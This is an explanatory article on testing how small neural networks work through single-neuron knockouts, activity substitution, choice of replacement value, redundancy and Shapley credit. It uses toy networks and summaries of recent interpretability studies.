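# Testing how a small neural network works: neuron knockouts, activity substitution and null baselines

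## What separates a causal claim from a correlation in a small network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many small arithmetic steps. These steps use fixed numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs are mostly right. No one writes down the resulting method, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards. They often start by noticing that some number inside the network rises and falls with something that matters to the task. That number may help produce the answer, or it may only correlate with it. To find out, researchers silence single neurons, replace a neuron's activity with activity recorded on another input, and compare the resulting change with the changes that many control interventions produce.

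### Units, hidden states and trajectories

A unit, or neuron, is one number in the network's internal state, which the network computes from the input and other units. The hidden state is the list of all unit values at one moment. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, also uses "neuron" to mean one entry in the list of numbers that a layer outputs.

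A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, computing each new hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state: h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)). The hidden state is therefore its only memory of earlier inputs. Suppose the task is running parity, which means reporting after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. Something in the hidden state must then differ between "odd so far" and "even so far". A trajectory is the sequence of values that a unit, or the whole hidden state, takes while the network processes one input sequence. The weights stay fixed while the unit values change.

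Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent networks to the choices of animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Networks of one to four units often predicted those choices better than classical psychological models. A network with one or two units has roughly 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, and a researcher can plot its entire state on one page.

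Small networks also suit experiments. A neuroscientist records from a fraction of an animal's cells and can never return the animal to the same brain state for a second try. The review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes artificial networks as "fully observable" and "fully malleable", which permits experiments that no one could do in a living brain. Researchers can alter any unit. If they fix any randomness in advance, the same input gives the same numbers each time, so a difference between two runs must come from what they changed.

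Network size limits tests of combinations, because n units form 2^n possible sets. Ten units form 1,024 sets, which a laptop can work through. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested every set of hidden units in 30 small recurrent networks trained on running parity. In the language model GPT-2 small, which has 144 of the components called attention heads, they ran the exhaustive test on only the 14 most influential heads. Testing all 144 would have meant about 2 × 10^43 sets.

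### What watching a network can establish

The oldest kind of evidence is the tuning curve, a plot of a unit's average activity against the value of some variable. A unit whose activity climbs steadily with the running count of ones looks like a counter. A more general tool is the probe, a simple and usually linear model that researchers fit to predict a variable from recorded activity. If the probe predicts the variable well on data it was not fitted to, the variable is "decodable". For continuous variables, the usual score is R², the share of the variable's variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect score is 1.

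Both methods only watch. The trouble with that is easiest to see in a network small enough to write out in full.

In a simple example network, the input is a single bit x, either +1 or −1, and three units a, b and c each store a copy of it. The output is y = a + 0.5b + 0c, which is 1.5 when x is +1 and −1.5 when x is −1. The network's answer is the sign of y. The three units have identical tuning curves, and each correlates perfectly with the answer. A probe fitted to c alone recovers the answer every time, even though c has no effect on the answer because its weight is zero.

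Recording more runs of normal operation would not identify the network's true rule, y = a + 0.5b. In normal operation, the units are either all at +1 or all at −1, and in both states other formulas, such as y = 1.5c and y = 0.5(a + b + c), give exactly the same output.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation between A and B would appear whether A caused B or some third thing caused both. In the three-unit network, the third thing is x. Every network has a possible common cause of this kind, because the input drives both the units and the answer. A researcher should therefore expect to find many correlations between units and the answer.

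The toy network needs no experiment, because the weight on c is plainly zero. In a trained recurrent network, though, a unit with no direct weight to the output can still affect it through other units one step later, and a neighbour may cancel the contribution of a unit with a large weight. Reading the weights gives good hypotheses, but one still has to work out their combined effect.

In larger systems too, a clean tuning curve does not establish whether the system uses a unit's activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from both neuroscience and artificial networks. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much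 the task depends on it. In other work the paper cites, however, altering units with a readable meaning did change the network's output.

### The base-digit study

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives a clear recent demonstration of the difference between correlation and causation, using a network trained to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. A straightforward method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. Each step produces a number that researchers can look for inside the network.

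The network was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each symbol in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. This one had ten layers, which is small for a language model but large compared with a four-unit recurrent network. Darade and Thorat trained three copies from different random starting points. The copies averaged 99.83% correct on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

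The probes then recovered the value from each step of the calculation. At the position of the symbol D, a linear probe recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. Late in the network, a probe could decode the final answer at the output positions with an R² of 0.94. Many researchers would have taken these results as enough to draw a diagram of how the network works.

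These probe scores were higher than those of a linear fit from the raw values of N, B and D, which reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient, so the network's internal state did make these quantities easier to decode. But Darade and Thorat also probed the same networks with their initial random weights, and the intermediate quantities were substantially decodable there too, in some cases nearly as well as after training. The untrained networks could not do the task, so a high probe score does not by itself show that a network uses the quantity.

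Darade and Thorat used causal tests to determine what the output positions take from the position of D. They first blocked that route layer by layer. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 reduced accuracy to 91.04%, and also blocking it in layer 1 reduced accuracy to 35.06%. Accuracy is therefore most sensitive to blocking very early in the network, while the quotient is most decodable slightly later, after layer 2.

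They then left the route open and changed what travelled along it. While the network processed one prompt (the base), they replaced the values that the output positions received from the position of D with the corresponding values from a second prompt (the donor). The quotient N/B^D depends on N, so if the output positions were getting the quotient from there, a donor with a different N should change the answer. With donors that differed only in N, or only in B, the network kept its original answer in 100% of cases. With donors that differed only in D, it gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries the digit position and nothing else that affects the answer, although a probe at the position of D can recover the quotient almost perfectly.

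Darade and Thorat draw a narrow conclusion. The swaps rule out the explanation suggested by the probe results, in which the network prepares the quotient at the position of D and sends it on. N, B and D instead reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and are combined there. Something like the quotient could still arise in that last computation, which the study does not analyze.

In a second case, *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current state. The pendulum's energy could be decoded from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They overwrote the energy component of the hidden layer with its value from another pendulum state and let the network finish its prediction. The change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy, and the effect was about 0.3 times that of overwriting a random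 direction. This makes physical sense, since the current angle and speed already determine the next ones. As a check, Liao and Cao attached a new readout for the pendulum's turning point, which does depend on energy. The same overwriting then gave a correlation of 0.97, which shows that the test can detect when a network uses the energy. However, the test overwrites only one direction, and Liao and Cao acknowledge that it would miss further copies of the energy elsewhere in the layer.

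*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a recurrent model that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Linear probes could decode many task variables, but removing the directions they found did about as much damage as removing random directions.

### Interventions, and what they can support

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Causality*, Pearl (2019) explains it with a garden sprinkler whose setting depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but turning the sprinkler on by hand reveals nothing about the season. Pearl writes turning it on by hand as do(Sprinkler = ON). Formally, this means replacing the equation by which the season sets the sprinkler with the constant ON and leaving every other equation unchanged. Only things downstream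 of the sprinkler, such as the wetness of the grass, can then change.

A network fits this scheme unusually well because its equations are all known and a few lines of code can edit them. Each unit i has an equation that gives its value h_i from the input and other units. The intervention do(h_i = v) deletes that equation and fixes the unit at v, while the rest of the network computes as usual. In a recurrent network, the intervention must also specify when the unit is fixed, because fixing it at a single step is a different experiment from fixing it along its whole trajectory. The effect is the difference in some measure of the output between the normal run and the altered run. Mueller and colleagues call this difference the indirect effect.

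In the three-unit network, setting x = +1 and applying do(c = −1) puts the units at +1, +1 and −1, a combination that no input produces. The formula y = 1.5c predicts an output of −1.5, and y = 0.5(a + b + c) predicts 0.5, but the actual output is still 1.5. This single altered run eliminates two explanations that a million ordinary runs could not rule out. Forcing the network into an unnatural state is harmless here but can cause serious problems in networks with more complicated equations.

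People tend to claim more than even a clear effect supports. According to Joshi and colleagues' scheme, an intervention can support the claim that changing a component changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the component is "the mechanism". Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish causal relevance (whether altering the unit matters) from causal role (what the unit computes).

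Three more exact terms help match claims to evidence. A component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if supplying its activity produces the behaviour in the stated setting, which normally includes the rest of the network running as usual. An intervention is specific if it changes the target behaviour more than it changes other behaviours, and more than matched control interventions do. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) applies a version of specificity to attention heads, counting a head only if removing it hurts the target task more than it hurts three matched comparison tasks.

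*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares swapping activity with removing components from a network's weights. It warns that a component may be important even if removing it does nothing, and unnecessary even if swapping its activity changes the answer. The usual reason is redundancy. In the three-unit network, for example, a and b hold the same bit and both feed the output.

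In a knockout, the researcher removes a unit's information and checks whether the behaviour persists. In a substitution, the researcher gives the unit the activity it had on another input and checks whether the network's answer shifts towards the answer for that input. With a null baseline, the researcher checks whether the change is larger than comparable interventions produce when the hypothesis is false.

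## Knocking out one neuron at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a network needs a unit is to remove it and see what breaks. In a small network, a researcher can do this to every unit in turn, so nobody has to guess beforehand which ones matter. A full sweep goes like this:

1. Run the intact network on a fixed set of inputs and save the outputs. If the network involves randomness, save the random draws too.
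2. Choose one unit and hold it at a fixed value, such as zero, at every time step.
3. Run the same inputs again, with the same random draws, and record how much the outputs change.
4. Restore the unit and move on to the next one.

The result is one effect size per unit. A network of n units needs n + 1 passes through the inputs, so 500 units take only 501 passes. Step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the knockouts accumulate, and the tenth unit's score also reflects the absence of the first nine.

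Researchers run the same loop on much larger systems. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removes neurons one at a time from image classifiers and measures accuracy on separate test images after each removal. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) zeroes one component of a language model at a time and records accuracy separately for each grammatical phenomenon tested. These separate scores show which components matter for which phenomena, which a single overall score would not show.

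### Accuracy and margin

The three-unit network, in which every unit copies x and the output is y = a + 0.5b + 0c, makes a good test case because its workings are already known. The margin is the distance between the output and zero, where the answer would flip. A sweep that sets each unit to zero gives these results:

| Unit set to zero | Output when x = +1 | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
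| none | 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| a | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| b | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| c | 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |

Silencing any one of the three units leaves accuracy unchanged. Unit c is in fact useless, but unit a supplies two thirds of the output. Accuracy changes only when an output crosses zero, and silencing a moves the output most of the way to zero without crossing it. The margin column shows the true order of importance.

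The lost margin matters when something else disturbs the network. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches the output. The intact network makes a mistake on about one in 740 inputs, because it takes a disturbance of at least three standard deviations to flip its answer. With neuron a silenced, one standard deviation is enough, and the network makes a mistake on about one in six.

A measure is saturated when it has no room left to move. Accuracy saturates near 100%, but also at the bottom, because removing a useful unit cannot make a network fail more often if it is already failing at a task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows both cases in a language model. On arithmetic problems, the right answer had an average log-probability of −7.44 (a probability of about 0.06%), so accuracy had no room to fall. On a copying task, the model was near its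 ceiling, where a large loss of confidence can leave every answer unchanged. Knocking out single attention heads still changed the log-probability of the right answer substantially and reproducibly, so the study used this measure to identify the important heads.

The three-unit result also has a direct counterpart in real models. In two of the combinations of model and task in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), knocking out a group of heads shrank the gap between the right answer and the competing answer but left the top answer essentially unchanged. The paper recommends reporting both measures, which seems clearly right because checking the top answer takes little extra work.

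Some published null results look weaker for this reason. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) took a recurrent network trained on a decision task and fitted one direction in its hidden state to each of four task variables. Removing any one of these directions at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, and the paper concludes that the network does not need them. That is correct for accuracy, but the same test would also class unit a as unneeded, so the result does not show whether the network normally uses those directions.

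### Which connections to cut

In a recurrent network, a unit's value goes to two places. It feeds the next hidden state through the recurrent weights, and it feeds the current output through the readout weights:

h(t) = f(W_rec h(t−1) + W_in x(t)), y(t) = W_out h(t)

Setting h_i to zero removes both unit i's influence on later states and its direct contribution to the output. Deleting column i of W_rec removes only the influence on later states, and deleting column i of W_out removes only the direct contribution to the output.

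A unit's recurrent output and its readout path can do different jobs, so it matters which one a knockout cuts. In a network that computes running parity, suppose one unit carries "odd so far" from step to step and a second unit only copies it to the output. Cutting the second unit's recurrent output does nothing, while cutting its readout path destroys the answer. The effects are reversed for the first unit if it has no readout weight of its own. Cutting both paths damages the answer whichever unit is knocked out, so it doesn't show which unit stores the parity and which only copies it.

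Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, made the narrower cut on each unit of a 512-unit network in turn. They had trained the network by reinforcement learning to move along a virtual track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to keep track of how far it had travelled. For each unit, Hawes and Nolan set the recurrent output to zero for a whole trial and left the unit's connections to the output layer intact. They then measured how far the most likely stopping point shifted along the track, and called this shift the unit's displacement score. This score is graded, so it avoids the saturation problem.

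The rule about using the same inputs is also harder to follow when the network acts on its surroundings. If a knockout changes when the network stops, it changes the network's next inputs, and the two runs diverge for reasons that have little to do with the unit. Hawes and Nolan avoided this by feeding the network a precomputed input sequence with the speed fixed at 1, regardless of the network's output.

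Small differences in where a knockout is applied can greatly change its measured effects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared two implementations of nominally the same knockout, on the same heads and inputs, that differed only in where inside the layer they intervened. Across heads, the effects measured with the two implementations had a correlation of 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Anyone who reports a knockout should therefore say exactly which number they overwrote and at which point in the computation.

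### What to put in the unit's place

A knocked-out unit still needs a value, because the rest of the network uses that value in its sums. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero mean "no information".

Setting a unit to zero can give a very different result from setting it to its mean. Suppose unit a in the example holds 5 + x instead of x, and the readout subtracts the 5, so that y = (a − 5) + 0.5b. Unit a carries the same information as before, and the intact network gives the same outputs. But setting a to zero now makes the output −5 + 0.5b, which is −4.5 when x is +1 and −5.5 when x is −1. The answer is therefore always "negative", and accuracy drops to 50%. Setting a to its mean, 5, makes the output 0.5b and leaves accuracy at 100%.

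The network can get the right answer every time from b alone, but a researcher who tested a only by setting it to zero would conclude that the network cannot do the task without it. Performance collapsed because zeroing a removed the constant 5, which the readout relied on and which does not depend on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same point more generally by splitting a component's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Mean replacement removes only the varying part, while zeroing also removes the average.

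Two other replacements are common. The researcher can hold the unit at its average for the current type of trial (a per-condition average) or give it the value it had on another, randomly chosen input (a resampled value). The table shows how all the replacements affect the offset network. The margin is negative when the answer is wrong.

| Value given to a | Output when x = +1 | Output when x = −1 | Accuracy | Average signed margin |
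|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal (5 + x) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| zero | −4.5 | −5.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| mean (5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| average for each value of x | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% | 1.5 |
| resampled (6 or 4 at random) | 1.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 or −1.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

A per-condition average removes only what varies within a condition. In the per-condition row, the knockout changes nothing if the conditions are the two values of x, because the average of a within each condition is then its normal value. The method is useful for studying variation within a condition, but it cannot show the effect of a unit whose role is to signal the condition.

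The average signed margin in the last column is 0.5 for all three replacements, although accuracy is 50% with zero or resampling and 100% with the mean. The margins are equal because the output is linear in a. A wrong constant shifts the output by the same amount in the same direction for both inputs, so it helps one answer exactly as much as it hurts the other. These effects don't cancel exactly in networks with curved response functions, but an averaged margin can still be a steadier guide than accuracy.

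*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) names two effects of a knockout, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage caused when the replacement value feeds false or contradictory information into later computation. Zeroing a in the offset network mostly causes spoofing, because the readout decodes a = 0 as x = −5.

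They proposed optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. For each component, it finds the constant that keeps the altered network's predictions as close as possible to the intact network's, averaged over inputs. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because even a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant in the mixture. In the offset network, minimising squared error gives a value of 5, the same as the mean.

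Li and Janson compared these methods in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean replacement and 17.7% as much as resampling. They argue that the rest was spoofing, because the best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. If they are right, nearly nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect in that experiment came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation requires an optimisation for every component, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing can remain, since there may be no truly uninformative value.

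In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units in image classifiers to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so zeroing does not always exaggerate a unit's effect. A likely reason is that these networks used the ReLU function, which outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative. Such a unit often outputs zero but may seldom output a value near its mean.

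Replacing activity with zeros can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) did the reverse of a knockout, keeping only the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction and replacing everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that had been counteracting the prediction.

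Replacing activity with zeros or with means sometimes gives similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, while knocking out five random heads lowered it by about 6. But mean replacement can hide a real difference between groups of heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, it lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison set.

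No single replacement value is safe in general, so a sensible sweep uses at least two and treats a unit's importance as doubtful if it depends on which value is used. When the replacement is random, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws it once for each head and keeps it for every comparison, so that chance differences between draws aren't mistaken for an effect. Replacing activity with zero may also push the whole network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, so *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its replacement values from another run.

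### Knockouts in recurrent networks

The offset problem has a real counterpart in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026), where Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms. The rhythms are named after the brain rhythms theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest, and together they span 4 to 50 cycles per second. A brief input pulse selects the rhythm, and the average activity of all the units must oscillate at that frequency after the pulse ends. Training also sets each unit's time constant, which governs how quickly the unit responds.

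Recordings suggested that fast units produce the fast rhythms. The rank correlation between a unit's time constant and the size of its gamma oscillation was −0.82, compared with −0.15 for theta. To test this causally, Yamaguti and Nakamura silenced units in steps of 10% of the population, starting with either the fastest or the slowest. As a control, they silenced random subsets of the same size, averaging over five subsets at each step. Unlike a one-at-a-time sweep, this design silences progressively larger groups of units.

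They also used two replacement values, zero and the unit's average activity during the current rhythm. They call the second "freeze". Freezing stops a unit from oscillating but keeps its average input to the rest of the network, much as setting a to 5 keeps the offset.

Freezing the fastest 10% of units reduced beta and gamma power to almost nothing (a median of 0.00 of the intact level for both). Freezing the slowest 10% left 0.96 of gamma power and 0.79 of beta power, and freezing the slowest 40% still left half of the gamma power. The output is a plain average over all 100 units, so freezing ten of them directly removes only those ten units' share. For gamma power to vanish, the other 90 must also have stopped producing a gamma rhythm that shows up in the average. Freezing 10% of the units abolished or strongly suppressed theta power whether those units were fast, slow or randomly chosen.

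Zeroing the slow units reduced beta and gamma too. Comparing this result with freezing suggests that the slow units supply a steady background level, which sets the frequency at which the rest of the network oscillates. Without that comparison, a researcher might have concluded that slow units help to generate fast rhythms.

Yamaguti and Nakamura add two qualifications. First, the frozen value differs from rhythm to rhythm, so it still carries information about which rhythm the network should produce. Freezing is therefore only a partial ablation under Li and Janson's definitions, and the finding is that slow units need not oscillate as long as they are held at their usual average level. Second, the silencing began at the start of each rhythm, so fast units might be needed to start gamma but not to sustain it.

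A knockout limited to a time window could separate those two possibilities. The researcher applies do(h_i(t) = v) only between two chosen steps, instead of at every t, and lets the unit run freely otherwise. If silencing the fast units during the first half-second prevents gamma, but silencing them later leaves it intact, their role is to start the rhythm. The network may recover after the window closes, and the speed of recovery is also informative.

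*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* builds a general method on such windows. The method combines them with a step-by-step linear approximation of the network to estimate which units influence which others at each moment. On synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, it recovered the working circuits with high precision. The paper also applied the method to networks constrained by mouse anatomy and trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior recordings. It found that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neurons, contributed to processing unexpected stimuli. It also found that some causal contributions were confined to particular times, and that analyses that average over time did not detect them.

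Researchers can also amplify a unit's activity instead of silencing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) did both, doubling the activity of certain units and also removing it. They trained recurrent networks, driven only by random noise, to reproduce the statistics of a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of emitting various symbols. In a 150-unit network trained on a two-state model, activity lingered in one region, crossed quickly to another, and later crossed back.

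Six units became active just as a crossing began, three for each direction. Torre and colleagues named them "kick neurons". To test whether these neurons cause the crossings, the researchers started runs from the same states with identical noise and multiplied the kick neurons' activity by 0 or by 2. Multiplying by 0 left the network's activity trapped where it was, while multiplying by 2 made it cross and overshoot the far region. Cutting off the noise to the larger populations that drive the kick neurons also trapped the activity, but doing the same to units outside those populations left the switching intact.

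Doubling the activity makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary knockout. Many interventions can stop a network from doing something simply by damaging it, but general damage doesn't easily explain why less activity gives no crossing and more activity gives a crossing that goes too far. Because the experiment acts on groups of three neurons, it cannot show whether each one is needed. The strength of the comparison with the control units depends on how well they match the kick neurons in size and activity.

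Hawes and Nolan's sweep knocks out one unit at a time, and its results suggest that recordings are a poor guide for choosing units. Units with similar activity along the track often had very different displacement scores. So did units that contributed equally to the leading principal components, which are the directions in which the population's activity varies most.

In a follow-up, Hawes and Nolan changed the units' activity itself, including along the readout path, by silencing it or multiplying it by factors such as 0.3 and 2.25. Altering less than 2% of the population shifted the stopping place predictably when they chose units by displacement score, but they needed to alter more units when they chose by contribution to the principal components. The scores came from runs at constant speed, while the follow-up looked at stopping and reward in the task itself, so it tested a real prediction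 instead of repeating the same measurement.

### Selective units and important units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied the mismatch between what a unit responds to and what it does. They asked whether the units with the clearest preferences are the ones that matter. They studied a network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer classifier for small photographs and a 50-layer classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the two photograph classifiers, a "unit" meant a whole feature map, one detector applied across the entire image.

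For each unit they computed a selectivity index, (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class of image that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set each unit's activity to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased.

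A unit's selectivity hardly predicted its importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the small-photograph classifier, where the negative relationship came mostly from early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network through them could be misleading.

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the knockouts but looked at each class separately. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Nobody had noticed such losses because a 23-point drop in one of 365 equally common classes lowers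 overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

Selectivity did predict the size of the largest drop in any one class. The worst of 365 classes will usually show some drop by luck, so this measure needs some care. But luck does not explain why the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. Removing a waterfall detector lowered performance on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, with a 50-point drop for waterfalls. Both studies can be right, because selective units matter little for average performance but a great deal for particular classes, which is another form of the saturation problem.

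Later results were mixed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) lists studies in which removing the more selective units, such as those tuned to edge orientation or linguistic features, did more damage, as well as studies that agreed with Morcos and colleagues. It also points out that even an improved knockout can only show whether a trained network relies on a selective unit, not whether the network needed to develop selective units.

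To investigate that second question, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need class-selective units, and that in some cases learning them made performance worse. A follow-up study found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images.

More recent sweeps often find that no single unit matters much. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) removed hidden units one at a time from a type of recurrent model trained to discriminate between stimuli, and no single removal significantly reduced performance. The two units whose removal reduced it most were not part of the sequence of activity that resembled the "time cells" of animal brains.

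*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) shows how misleading such a result can be. One unit in its language model distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from content words. Silencing the unit changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of log-probability. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, which takes the distinction away from every unit that carries it, harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The network relied heavily on the distinction, but so many units carried it that losing any one of them made almost no difference.

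## Redundant neurons and joint knockouts

In the three-unit network, where y = a + 0.5b + 0c, silencing a or b alone does not lower accuracy. Silencing both makes the output zero for every input, so accuracy falls to chance, 50%. A researcher who measured only accuracy after single knockouts might conclude that neither unit matters.

The margin shows that a and b matter, but margins don't always help. In a different network, a copies x, a second unit d computes x − a, and the output is y = a + d. Normally d is zero on every input. Silencing a makes d equal x, so the output and its margin stay the same. Silencing d alone also changes nothing, but silencing both makes the output zero. Unit d is a dormant backup, but in recordings and single knockouts it looks just like a dead unit that is always zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score based only on a unit's activity, output gradient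 and single-knockout effect in the intact network can reliably tell a dormant backup from a dead unit.

Backups of this kind exist in trained models. In GPT-2 small, on the two-name task that Li and Janson also used, three attention heads normally help write the right name to the output. Silencing all three changes the margin between the right name and the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Silencing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

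If D(S) is the damage from silencing the set S, the pairwise interaction is

I(a, b) = D({a, b}) − D({a}) − D({b}).

For accuracy in the three-unit network, the interaction is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 percentage points. For the margin it is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, so the two contributions add up, and the redundancy comes entirely from the threshold at which the answer flips. Whether two units count as redundant can therefore depend on what the researcher measures. For a and d in the second network, however, the interaction is 1 even on the margin.

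Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, and some backups only show up when several units are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids the search by starting from a set of components already known to matter. It measures each candidate's knockout effect with that set intact and again with the set removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grew. On the two-name task, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. When the researchers silenced the three main heads but froze the backups they had found at their normal output, so that they could not react, the margin dropped sharply, which shows that these heads carry out the repair.

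A network can compensate for a knockout without a backup unit. Transformers rescale their running total at each layer, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. The same study found that the backup heads stood out more clearly when the rescaling was held fixed, so rescaling doesn't explain its result.

### Six neurons that vote

A distributed code, in which many units each carry part of the same signal, also hides individual contributions. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified one such code in Llama-3.1-8B, made up of six neurons spread over six layers. These neurons raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of silencing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are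 identical and grows as they differ more. Silencing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while silencing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

Six neurons have only 2^6 = 64 subsets, so Shilov and colleagues tested them all. They first silenced the other neurons in those six layers, apart from four that are active on a large share of all prompts, and then varied which of the six they kept:

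| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| all except the two strongest partners | 0.65 |
| only the strongest neuron | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six neurons produces most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes little. Two of the others can replace it, with a divergence of about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Knocking out the neurons one at a time would have missed all six.

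Not every group is this redundant. Removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The subset test for "an" used only 100 prompts, all chosen because the six neurons were already known to be necessary and sufficient on them, so those neurons may be more or less redundant on other text.

### Dividing the credit

A fair ranking of units has to take account of what each one does when others are missing. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a coalition in game theory, does this by averaging. Start with every unit silenced, restore the units one at a time in a random order, and credit each unit with the improvement that occurs when it returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

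φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out unit i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come back before i.

In the three-unit network, accuracy is 0.5 with all units silenced. Restoring either a or b raises it to 1, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each is restored before the other in half of the orders, so each has an average contribution of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Restoring c never adds anything, so its contribution is 0.

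| Unit | Accuracy lost when silenced alone | Shapley value for accuracy | Shapley value for margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values for accuracy add up to 0.5, the difference in accuracy between the intact network and the silenced one. The values always add up to this difference, which is one reason researchers like the method. Single-knockout effects don't have to, and here they add up to zero.

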